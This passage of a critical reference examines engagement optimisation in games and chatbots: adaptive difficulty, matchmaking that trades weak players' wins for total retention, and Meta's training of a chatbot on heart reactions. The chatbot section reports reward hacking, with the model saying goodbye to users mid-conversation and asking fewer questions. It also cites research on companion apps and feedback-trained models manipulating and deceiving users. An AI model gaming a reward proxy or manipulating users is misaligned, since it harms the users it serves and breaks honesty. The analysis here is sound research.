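EA estimated the two leaving rates from the histories of past players, separately for every level and trial. Now let R(k, t) be the number of rounds a player at that position can be expected to play from then on, counting the one about to start:

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − c_W)·R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − c_L)·R(k, t+1)

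The 1 is the current round. The middle term covers players who win and stay, and the last covers those who lose and stay. Players who leave add nothing. (Xue and colleagues print R(k+1, t) in the middle term, although in their model a winner starts the next level at trial 1.) The software calculates the values backwards. Finishing the game is worth 0 further rounds, and a player who reaches the thirtieth trial of a level counts as having 1 round left, which stops the calculation from running forever.

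The game can change only w. Collecting the terms that contain it gives

R(k, t) = 1 + (1 − c_L)·R(k, t+1) + w·[(1 − c_W)·R(k+1, 1) − (1 − c_L)·R(k, t+1)]

This is a straight line in w, so its highest point is always at one end. If a win leads to more future rounds than a loss does, after allowing for people who leave, the bracket is positive and the system sets w to its upper bound. If a loss leads to more, the system sets w to its lower bound.

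A rule that uses only the easiest and hardest boards available on a level seems to conflict with the votes in *Leveling up fun*, but the conflict may be smaller than it seems, because an easy board may still be a moderate challenge. The assumption that leaving rates do not depend on w, which makes the line straight, is more doubtful. It implies that someone who has just lost on a nearly hopeless board is as likely to leave as someone who has just lost on an easy one at the same level and trial. If hopeless boards drive more people away, the true line is curved and the best setting could lie between the extremes.

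### What the rule does near the end of the game

The following calculation is this reference's own, based on two win rates that Xue and colleagues report. On the last level a win ends the game, so R(k+1, 1) is 0 and the bracket is always negative. The rule therefore picks the lowest win rate on every trial. On one level of EA's game, players won 15% of rounds on the hardest board and 75% on the easiest. Suppose the last level has the same boards and 5% of players leave after each loss. Every trial then looks like the one before, and the recursion shortens to

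R = 1 / (1 − 0.95(1 − w))

The share of players who ever finish is w times that number.

| | Hardest board | Easiest board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a round | 15% | 75% |
| Expected rounds on the level | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Players who ever finish | 78% | 98% |

The 30-trial cap has little effect, because only about two players in a thousand would reach it on the hardest board. The rule selects the left-hand column, which yields four times as many rounds, even though 22% of the people who reached the last level would leave without finishing the game. Some players want a hard ending and might choose that column for themselves, but the rule would apply it to everyone.

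On earlier levels, the rule can favor easy boards instead. Suppose every level has these boards, and 5% of players leave after a loss and 1% after a win. Ignoring the cap, the rule then picks the hardest boards on the last eight levels and the easiest boards on every level before them. EA's game had more than two hundred levels, so under these assumptions most players would only ever get the easiest boards. But if players were as likely to leave after a win as after a loss, the rule would pick the hardest boards throughout, because each win uses up one of a limited number of levels. Frustration affects the rule's choice only if it makes players more likely to leave after a loss than after a win.

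Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly to avoid a system that rushed players to the end by making everything too easy. A count of rounds always favours some repetition over the shortest path.

### The live test at EA

EA changed the win rate through the random seed, a number from 0 to 99 that determines the starting board. During an early limited release, the company measured how often players won with each seed. The live system then picked at random from the five seeds that best matched the target win rate, so that players didn't keep getting the same board. Players were unlikely to notice, because starting boards vary anyway. A seed also affects only the person playing it, whereas when a system matches people against each other, someone has to lose.

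The trial began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. The game kept assigning seeds at random to a control group, and EA enlarged the other group in three phases.

| Phase | Share of players on the new system | Duration | Gain in rounds | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | About a month | 4.4% to 4.5% | 4.4% to 4.8% |
| 2 | 40% | About a month | 7.0% to 7.9% | 7.9% to 9.0% |
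| 3 | 70% | Four months, still running at publication | 6.3% to 7.2% | 7.3% to 8.0% |

The ranges cover iPhones and Android phones, which EA analysed separately. Revenue did not differ significantly between the groups. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mostly retained players who were likely to quit, and that such players seldom spend money. They report no measure of enjoyment or approval.

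The trial still offers some support for the system. Between levels 21 and 80, the number of remaining players fell most steeply at spikes in difficulty, as one would expect if people were giving up in frustration. Where losses drive players away, the rule tends to favour easier boards. When it kept recommending them for a particular level, EA's designers took this as a sign that the level was too hard and could lower its standard difficulty for everybody. The flat revenue is also evidence against the suspicion that EA was making levels harder to sell help with them.

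However, Xue and colleagues do not say how often the system chose an easier board and how often a harder one. The published totals don't show whether the extra rounds came from stuck players who got through a bad level or from players who would have finished sooner and had to try again.

### Easier boards for lapsing players

The experiment by Ascarza and colleagues removes that ambiguity, because the company they studied only ever made boards easier. Their data cover 12 weeks of play. Each midnight the software counted the rounds each player had played in the past week, and the fewer they had played, the easier it made their boards the next day. The mildest setting made neighbouring pieces 20% more likely to share a colour, and the strongest made them twice as likely. The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because after that the treatment affected how much people played, which in turn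 affected how easy their boards were.

| First-day result | Usual boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 37% | 51% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Players who returned within a week | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Players who returned within two weeks | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Easier boards had a modest effect on returning, bringing back about three more players in every hundred the next day. The effect on rounds played looks larger, partly because of the game's rules. Players have five lives, lose one with each failed round and regain one every half hour, so someone who wins more can play for longer without enjoying the game any more. Ascarza and colleagues therefore looked separately at players who still had lives left. The share who started another round within ten minutes rose from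 81.8% to 83.9%, which suggests that easier boards also made people more willing to continue.

Easier boards also raised spending, even though players used fewer of the boosters the game sells to help with hard levels. Booster use fell from 2.3% to 2.0% of rounds. From level 40 onwards, every twentieth level ends at a gate, where the player waits five days or pays about a dollar to pass. Players with easier boards were more willing to pay, and real-money payments to pass a gate rose from 0.105% to 0.124% of the rounds played by people stopped at one. Together with the extra play, this brought in roughly 7 or 8 cents more per player over 30 days, an estimate based on average prices because the company kept its exact revenue secret.

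Players who had already failed many times at their current level increased their play more than the average player. This is the study's best support for the defenders' view, since it fits the idea that these players wanted to continue but were stuck. The extra payments at gates are harder to count as a service to them, because the company built the gates and a run of easy wins made people more willing to pay to get through.

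Ascarza and colleagues found no group of players that the easier boards harmed, though they had expected that people who enjoy a challenge might react badly to the game becoming too easy. They do not establish what happens when normal difficulty returns. If easy boards keep players from improving, those players may find the ordinary game harder than they would have without help, and thirty days of rising play would not reveal this.

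### Newer systems, and systems with a target

Keeping players engaged is still a common goal. In *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, Mi and Gao (2025) treat falling play time as a sign that a player is about to leave. If play time keeps dropping within a single challenge, they take the challenge to be too hard, and their system makes it easier. If play time drops from one challenge to the next, they take the player to be bored, and the system makes the game harder. In a six-week trial, 100 people tried seven kinds of game, each in an adaptive version, a simplified adaptive version and a fixed one. On average, people played the full adaptive version most and gave it the highest scores on a questionnaire about immersion, presence, flow and absorption.

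Unlike EA's trial, this one asked players about their experience. But absorption is a poor guide to whether players endorse the time they spent, because someone who loses track of time and misses a night's sleep would score highly. The statistical evidence is also weaker than 100 participants would suggest. Mi and Gao report a test result of 14 for both play time and questionnaire scores. That is the highest possible value for a comparison of three versions across seven games, so they seem to have compared seven averages. The versions came out in the same order in every kind of game, but we can't tell much from the test about how much individual players differed.

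Other developers set a target and try to hit it. *DL-DDA* (Ben Or, Kolomenkin and Shabat, 2021) describes a system from the mobile games company Playtika that decided how many points each player needed to complete an eight-day event. The system minimises what the paper calls a user experience loss, which grows when a player's requirement is far from what that player is likely to achieve and when similar players face different requirements. Both terms concern difficulty, and neither includes players' reports of their experience. The product team wanted 8% to 10% of players to complete the event. Under the old hand-written rules, 12.0% of about 800,000 players did, compared with 8.7% of about 200,000 on the new system. The new system was judged better because it came closer to the target, which meant that a smaller share of its players finished. It also treated players more evenly. Of 200 groups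 of similar players, 5 had a completion rate above 16%, compared with 49 under the old rules.

In *Fast Game Content Adaptation Through Bayesian-based Player Modelling*, González-Duque, Palm and Risi (2021) let the designer choose how long a puzzle should take. They estimate the time t that a particular player will need and look for a puzzle that maximises −(t − g)², where g is the designer's target. With g set to three minutes, they could find a suitable Sudoku in fewer than five puzzles. They modelled performance instead of engagement because a designer may sometimes want a puzzle that is hard for this player. Unlike EA's rule, theirs doesn't reward making the player spend longer than the designer intended.

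Such a system still depends on a sound measure of difficulty. *Beyond Asking* (2026) describes software that generates levels for a shooting game. A bot plays each level, and the software edits it until the measured difficulty is within 0.06 of the target. Faster firing and more waves of enemies stopped raising the measured difficulty at about 0.27, because weak enemies flew past without coming near the ship. A designer who judged difficulty by counting enemies would have wrongly thought the level was still getting harder. The measured difficulty rose further when weak enemies were replaced with stronger kinds that aimed at the ship, stayed on screen and took more hits to kill.

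### How players react to hidden adjustment

The usual advice is to hide difficulty adjustments from the player. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend making changes while the player's character is dead or between scenes, or changing things the player has not yet seen. Mi and Gao avoid altering a character's visible strengths for the same reason.

One argument for secrecy is that players who understand the system can exploit it. *Dynamic game difficulty balancing*, an encyclopedia article, describes an example from the game designers Andrew Rollings and Ernest Adams, in which a game set each level's difficulty by the player's results on earlier levels. Players noticed and began to play badly on purpose just before a hard level. Players could have exploited the policy that Ascarza and colleagues studied just as easily, by playing fewer than twenty rounds a week to qualify for easier boards. Once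 players do this, their results no longer measure their skill, and the system adapts to faked behavior.

Concern for players' feelings is a weaker reason to hide difficulty adjustment than designers have assumed. Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, ran two experiments in which they varied whether a game adapted and what they told people about it. In the first, 120 people played a short shooting game. For half of them, the clock ran slower if they were doing badly and faster if they were doing well. Some players heard nothing about this, some heard that the timer would adapt, and some heard exactly how. The adaptive clock made players more immersed, and so did a full explanation, even when their clock didn't adapt. Several players tried to use the feature to gain extra time.

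The second experiment gave 60 people a different game for 20 minutes, in which enemies became easier or harder depending on how the player had done. Being told about the adaptation raised immersion nearly as much as the adaptation itself, and the effect lasted to the end. Neither experiment found that knowing about real adaptation reduced its benefit. Denisova and Cairns conclude that developers need not always worry about telling players that a game adapts. The results also point to a risk in testing these systems, which is that people may report a better experience simply because they expect one.

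In both experiments, players heard about the adaptation before they began, so they could treat the help as one of the rules. Finding out afterwards may feel different, because players then have to reconsider a win they had already counted as their own. Murphy and Bourazeri warn in *Transparent and Adaptive Gaming* that opaque adjustment can also frustrate players and make a game seem less fair.

What players hear about the purpose of the adjustment probably matters too. Denisova and Cairns told participants that the game would respond to how well they played, and most took this as an offer of help. They did not tell anyone that the game might give them a harder board because they would stop playing if they won.

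## Matching opponents to keep people playing

When two people compete, a game can make the match easier for one only by making it harder for the other. Most competitive games pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy a fair contest. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) questioned that assumption in *EOMM*, short for Engagement Optimized Matchmaking, a method that pairs players so that as few as possible stop playing. Several of the researchers worked at EA, including Su Xue, who also led the company's study of puzzle boards.

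### Pairing players by their risk of quitting

EOMM relies on the observation that people's recent results predict whether they will quit. In one of EA's games, the share of players who stopped for seven days after a match varied with their last three results:

| Last three results, latest last | Churn |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6% to 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
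| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose A has just lost twice and B has just won twice. If A beats B, their combined risk is about 7.6% (2.7% for A plus 4.9% for B). If B wins, it is about 8.8% (5.1% for A plus 3.7% for B). A system that minimises the combined risk will therefore favour a win for A, although losing raises B's risk from 3.7% to 4.9%.

The system can't decide who wins, but it can choose who meets whom. It first estimates each player's risk of churn after a win, a loss and a draw. A skill rating then gives the chance of each result against each possible opponent. For players i and j, the combined risk is

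risk(i, j) = Σ P(o) × [cᵢ(o) + cⱼ(o)]

where the sum runs over the possible results o, P(o) is the chance of each result, and cᵢ(o) and cⱼ(o) are the two players' risks after it. The software then looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total. Four waiting players can pair off in three ways, but 100 players can do so in more than 10⁷⁸ ways, so it uses a standard algorithm that finds the best set without checking them all.

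An example with four players and no draws shows what the lowest total can mean for individuals. A and C are strong players who have each lost twice, and B and D are weaker players who have each won twice. A strong player beats a weaker one 80% of the time (an invented figure).

| | Fair pairs: A–C and B–D | Uneven pairs: A–B and C–D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for A and C | 50% | 80% |
| Churn risk for A and C | 3.9% each | 3.2% each |
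| Chance of winning for B and D | 50% | 20% |
| Churn risk for B and D | 4.3% each | 4.7% each |
| Total risk | 16.4% | 15.7% |

EOMM would choose the uneven pairs. B and D are likely to lose and become more likely to quit, but the total risk of quitting falls because A and C's risk drops by a larger amount. Each percentage point of risk counts equally in the total, whichever player bears it, so a company that watches only the total will see an improvement and miss B and D's increased risk.

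The same players need not always be disadvantaged, since B might get an easy match after a few defeats. The table of churn rates doesn't show that results cause people to quit. People who lose three times in a row may be newer or more tired than others, and some of them would have stopped anyway. Chen and colleagues also assume that an opponent affects a player's risk only through the result, so they predict the same risk after a narrow defeat as after a humiliating one.

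### When fair matches are the worst choice

Chen and colleagues work out when fair matching would be a mistake. Suppose a player's churn risk depends only on the result of the next match. A decisive match produces one winner and one loser, and a draw produces two people who drew. If evenly matched players draw more often, fair matching is the worst possible policy when

c(win) + c(loss) < 2c(draw)

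If a player's risk of quitting were, for example, 3% after a win, 5% after a loss and 4.5% after a draw, the two players' risks would add up to 8 points after a decisive match and 9 after a draw. If the total were lower after a draw, fair matching would be the best policy.

However, the condition matters only if evenly matched games produce more draws, and in EA's data they barely did. About 20% of matches ended in a draw whatever the gap in skill, and the researchers fixed the chance at 20% in their simulation. If churn depended only on the next result, every pair would then have the same combined risk, 0.2 × 2c(draw) + 0.8 × [c(win) + c(loss)], and it would make no difference who played whom. With the chance of a draw fixed, EOMM can gain only from differences between players, such as the winning and losing streaks of A and B.

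### The simulation

To test the method, Chen and colleagues used records of 36.9 million one-on-one matches played by 1.68 million players in the first half of 2016. They fitted a model of churn, now defined as not playing another such match within eight hours, which includes players who win and then go to bed. They then drew a pool of simulated players, paired them, and used their models to simulate the results and who quit. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pool size.

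| Players waiting | Retained with skill matching | Retained with EOMM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.96 | 104.24 | +0.3% |
| 300 | 156.05 | 157.50 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 209.37 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 261.19 | +0.8% |

In the four larger pools, EOMM retained on average about 0.7% more players per round than skill matching. (The paper's text gives gains of 1.1% and 0.6% for the two largest pools, but these match the comparison with random pairing.) In the smallest pool, it retained fewer players than skill matching. Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness matters more in a small pool, but over 10,000 rounds chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The result is also odd because EOMM chose pairs using the same churn model that determined who quit, which should have favoured it at every pool size.

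The choice of opponent had little effect on churn in this simulation. Even a policy designed to lose as many players as possible retained only 1% to 2% fewer than EOMM. Chen and colleagues get a figure of 15% more players retained by compounding the 0.7% gain over 20 matches (1.007²⁰ ≈ 1.15), but they didn't simulate 20 matches in a row. Only about 52% of players stayed after each simulated round. At that rate, about two in a million would remain after 20 rounds, so a 15% increase would add very few players.

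A simulation also does not show that any particular game uses the method. Many players of *Marvel Rivals*, a team shooting game from NetEase, believe it does. The game's official account denied this on 12 August 2025, according to Endless Mode's *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash* (2025). PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals reminds players it doesn't use 'EOMM'* quotes reviews that blame EOMM for one-sided matches, but points out that people are bad at judging what chance can produce. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) calculates that about 3% of players will lose five perfectly even matches in a row. NetEase engineers have published research on engagement matching, and *EnMatch*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, describes a method meant to raise engagement while keeping games fair. This research shows that the company is interested in the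 idea, but not which matchmaking system *Marvel Rivals* uses.

### Who loses when total play rises

EOMM optimizes one round of matches at a time. In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (*Management Science*), Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei plan over a player's whole time in the game. They prove that total play is finite under any matchmaking policy, so the advantage over skill matching can't keep growing as the 15% calculation implies.

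Their simplest model has strong and weak players. A strong player always beats a weak one, and players of equal skill each win half the time. Anyone who loses twice in a row quits for good, so players are at risk after a loss and safe after a win. The policy that maximizes total engagement matches as many safe weak players as possible against at-risk strong players. The strong player wins and stays, while the weak player loses but doesn't quit yet. Most other players face opponents of their own level.

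The equations show what this costs the weak player. Engagement here counts each match after which a player is still in the game. Let S be the expected total for a safe player and R the total for one at risk. With skill matching, both levels of player have the same equations:

S = 1 + ½S + ½R

R = ½ + ½S

A safe player always stays for at least one more match, and is then equally likely to be safe or at risk. A player at risk has a 50% chance of winning, and a player who wins stays for one more match and is safe again. On average, a safe player therefore stays for five more matches (S = 5) and a player at risk for three (R = 3).

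The best policy has its largest advantage when the population starts with equal numbers of safe weak players and strong players at risk. Each time a weak player becomes safe, the system has them lose to a strong one. The first equation for weak players becomes S = 1 + R, which gives S = 3. The paper reports the gain in the total, and the split between the two groups follows from its equations.

| Expected engagement | Skill matching | Best policy for the total |
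|---|---|---|
| Weak player who starts safe | 5 | 3 |
| Strong player who starts at risk | 3 | 9 |
| Both together | 8 | 12 |

Total engagement rises by 50%, while the weak player's falls by 40%. The weak player also wins only a quarter of their matches instead of half. If the game started with more strong players at risk than safe weak ones, adding one more safe weak player would raise the total by 9, but only 3 of that would come from the newcomer's own play. The other 6 would come from strong players who stay longer because they can beat the newcomer.

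When weak players greatly outnumber strong ones, the best policy sometimes even pits weak players who are already at risk of quitting against strong opponents. In this model, those weak players are certain to lose and quit. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also consider a game in which weak players can pay to become strong. If the company counts these payments as well as play, the best policy gives paying players priority for weak opponents over non-paying strong players in the same position.

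The gains would be smaller in practice because real players sometimes beat stronger opponents and don't all quit after two losses. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), an announcement from the journal's publisher, says the researchers analysed 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess. Using a model fitted to past games, they calculated that the best policy would produce 4% to 6% more engagement than skill matching, but they did not test the policy on Lichess players. Skill matching did better than random matching in every variant in the study's appendix, by 1.5% to 7.8%, so it looks like a sensible default for chess even if engagement is the only aim.

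Lei says in the announcement that careful matchmaking can extend participation "without sacrificing overall balance". The model partly supports this, since the policy makes uneven matches only where they raise total participation and otherwise mostly pairs equals. Skill matching also drives away some strong players, who might prefer the new policy. But overall balance can hide a large shift of wins from one group to another. In a game without draws, the average win rate is 50% however the system pairs people, because every match has one winner and one loser. Weak players could lose three matches in four without changing that average.

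Bots, or computer-controlled opponents, could take some of those losses instead. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* says better matchmaking could reduce the percentage of bots by 3%, and presents this as a benefit. Players may well prefer human opponents, but when a person replaces a bot that was meant to lose, that person has to lose instead.

### A live test in *Call of Duty*

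In early 2024, Activision, the publisher of the shooting game *Call of Duty*, tested matching players less strictly by skill. It loosened the skill limits on matches for half of its North American players in *Modern Warfare III* and kept the usual settings for the other half. After a month, it divided players into ten equal groups by skill. With the looser limits, fewer of the bottom 90% returned within 14 days and more of the top 10% did, but fewer players returned overall. About 80% of players became more likely to quit a match, while the top 10% became less likely to. Very one-sided matches became more common at every skill level.

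Activision didn't choose opponents according to anyone's risk of quitting, so this was not a test of EOMM. But it does show that strong players gained from facing weaker opponents, at those opponents' expense, which a single average would have hidden. Looser matching was worse for both the summed objective and most players, which suggests that maximizing the objective can also serve most players. Activision argues that even the best players would eventually suffer from looser matching, because as weaker players left, those just above them would become the new bottom group and start leaving too.

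When Activision tried tighter skill matching, 90% of players became less likely to abandon a match, but the most skilled players had a worse experience. The company said it was looking for a balance and didn't adopt the change, though a simple vote might have approved it. Activision also compares its measures with players' own reports, and says that people who report less fun tend to abandon more matches.

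A matchmaking system that optimizes only for same-day retention could end up keeping losing players losing. *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?* (linxiagong, 2025) looks back on four years of matchmaking research. Some patterns of wins and losses raised the share of players who kept playing that day, but later work found that a sudden win after a losing streak often made people stop. EA's seven-day figures had shown the opposite, with the lowest churn among players who lost twice and then won. linxiagong argues that keeping people playing through rage inevitably leads them to quit in rage.

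One solution in the post is to lower a player's short-term skill rating sharply after several losses, so that the next opponents are weaker, and to raise it gradually after a win. Those matches are fair if the player is tired or having a bad day, but if the losses were bad luck, the new opponents face an underrated player.

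## Training a chatbot on heart reactions

Game companies judge satisfaction mostly by whether people keep playing, but chatbot users sometimes show approval more directly. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues, who worked at Meta, trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested them on live users. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them, but it also started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking.

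### Users or paid raters

Han and colleagues prefer hearts to paid annotators' judgements because annotators may not want what users want. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) add that annotators judge isolated exchanges outside any real task, whereas users judge answers to their own problems and have needs that change as a conversation goes on. They also note that the amount of annotated data depends on the labelling budget.

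Annotators also disagree with each other. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators compared pairs of replies from Meta's character chatbots and picked the more engaging one. Reward models trained on these choices matched a single annotator's pick only 59% to 62% of the time, hardly better than before training. On pairs where three annotators all agreed, the models matched their pick 71% to 73% of the time.

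The people who leave hearts are an unrepresentative sample of users. Hearts are more common in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing. If someone asks for a train time, gets the right answer and closes the app, the data shows no heart, just as it would if the answer had been wrong.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After controlling for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images on that first day, they found that a share of hearted messages ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up reactions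 was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down reactions with 7% lower odds.

These are changes in odds, so if 40% of users would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds would make it about 42%. Ten percentage points is a very large difference for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages, and the best result in the later trial was a rise of 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, which this analysis can't show, a rise of that size would increase the odds by only about 0.02%. The correlation suggests that people who leave hearts like the chatbot, but it doesn't suggest that earning more hearts will bring anyone back.

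### Predicting a heart

The reward model, P[Love], estimates the chance that a message will receive a heart. Its training data contained a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label s, which is 1 for a heart and 0 for none. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised their share of the examples to 10%. Training reduces the average of

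−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted chance of a heart. If a message did get one, a prediction of 10% costs 2.3 and a prediction of 50% costs 0.7. The extra hearts make the raw predictions too high, but they should have little effect on which of two replies scores better.

An annotator compares two replies to the same message, but a user sees only one, so a heart may reflect the user's good mood or an earlier reply. Han and colleagues tested part of this problem by taking a public dataset of paired replies and keeping one reply from each pair. A model trained on the single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than one trained on pairs. However, the labels in that dataset still came from people comparing replies, so the test provides little evidence about hearts left for some other reason.

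On new data, P[Love] scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions in live tests. They suggest using such scores to block the release of a version that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

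Those other checks matter because P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to get hearts, so the 0.95 correlation doesn't show that the predictions remain reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise them.

### Three versions of the chatbot

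The researchers started from Llama 3, Meta's language model, and trained three versions, each with a different weight on hearts. All three used weights of 0.7 for a helpfulness score and 0.3 for a safety score, both learned from annotators. For each training prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty discouraged large departures from the original model.

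| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero. Applying the usual formula for comparisons to the score differences suggests a real but modest loss, with the helpfulness model picking a typical baseline reply over a moderate one about 52% of the time and over an aggressive one about 56% of the time.

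P[Love] predicted larger gains than the live trial showed. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Both figures lie within the trial's margin of error, so the gap could be chance, but such a gap is also expected when training exploits a model's mistakes.

Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but barely changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users in other kinds of conversation may not want this tone. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their past conversations. They classed 84.5% as preferring serious, formal answers and 4.9% as preferring casual, friendly ones. Meta's users may well differ, but a reward based on the few people who leave hearts could easily fail to reflect what such a majority prefers.

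### Why it kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart on the last message of a conversation as a friendly goodbye. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In most of those conversations, the user had presumably already decided to leave. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye in conversations that users weren't trying to end.

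In one example, the aggressive version said goodbye after each of a string of gibberish messages. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version. But in one of their samples comparing the moderate version with the baseline, the moderate version answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Its rate of "bye" had also nearly tripled.

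The word "bye" explains little of the increase in hearts. If a "bye" message earns twice the average number, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The rest must come from the warmer tone and other changes, which may include subtler ways of closing a conversation. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user said their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind. The higher-scoring reply left out that question and offered a list of resources.

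Some users probably liked getting fewer questions, since a chatbot that ends every answer by offering more help can be tiresome. Han and colleagues don't report whether conversations became shorter or fewer people returned, so we can't tell from the trial whether the change was an improvement.

Rewarding engagement would have the opposite effect. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 farewells to six companion apps and found that 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or similar tactics to keep the user talking. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity drove the increase, not enjoyment, and people also became more likely to say they would stop using the app. The study doesn't show that these apps were trained on engagement, but rewarding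 a system for extra messages could teach it the same tactics.

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how the two kinds of reward diverge, using a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. The robot chose how fast to speak and how much detail to give, and gradually favoured whatever had earned the most reward. It used fast, detailed speech 1.7% of the time when it was rewarded for conversations that ended in thanks or a farewell, and 25.1% of the time when it was rewarded for conversations of at least two turns. The 1.7% figure is based on only eight conversations, none of which ended in thanks or a farewell, so the robot may have stopped using that style too early.

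### How firm the numbers are

Each version of Meta's chatbot answered at least a million prompts, which amounts to about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. If the baseline and moderate versions were equally good at earning hearts, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between them about 3.4% of the time (p = 0.034). The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase runs from under 1% to almost 19%.

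This calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions, and one user may send dozens of prompts. Some people leave hearts freely and others never do, so a million prompts from a smaller number of users contain less information than a million prompts from different people. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simple case in which everyone sends m prompts. The true variance is then larger than the naive estimate by a factor of

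1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike one person's results are, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. The moderate result loses significance at the usual 5% level if the variance is about 17% larger than Han and colleagues assumed. With ten prompts per user, a ρ of 0.02 would be enough. The aggressive result would survive a variance almost nine times as large.

Deng and colleagues simulated data in which some users contributed far more observations than others, and found that the true variance was about three times the naive estimate. With an error of that size, the 28% increase would still be clear, but the 9.7% increase would be inconclusive. That would weaken Han and colleagues' case for the moderate version, which they favour as a healthy balance between hearts and helpfulness.

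An average rate of heart reactions can also hide harm to a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable.

### Refusals, and the proposed fix

People rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. P[Love] therefore gave some proper refusals low scores, and Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated. Removing unsafe examples from the training data with a simple classifier made little difference. In the end they kept those examples and relied on the separate safety reward.

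That reward didn't fully prevent the problem. Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one. Wrongful refusals fell by 1.1 points in the moderate version, so users who dislike refusals were partly right. In the aggressive version they fell by only 0.3 points, despite a similar rise in violations.

The design of the training helps to explain the needless farewells too. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so for a prompt in the heart set, predicted hearts decided which of the four replies won. Helpfulness affected training only through other prompts. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell to someone who has just said hello would then get no reward, while a farewell to someone going to bed still could. But the helpfulness score comes from annotators, so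 they could also block the reward for replies that users like.

A search assistant on the Chinese social platform RedNote uses a similar rule. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, calculate its reward as

R = B × U

where U is a weighted average of qualities that users like, such as brevity, and B is a geometric mean of basic requirements, such as factual accuracy. Suppose there are two requirements, and a reply scores 1 on one and 0.04 on the other. B is then 0.2 (ignoring a small constant that keeps it above zero), so the reply loses four fifths of its reward however pleasant it is. In a live test, the rate at which people searched again fell by 2.81%. This suggests that the rule can work in a real product, but the rewards came from fixed rules and language-model judges, which may be harder to charm than users are.

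### Other systems trained on users' responses

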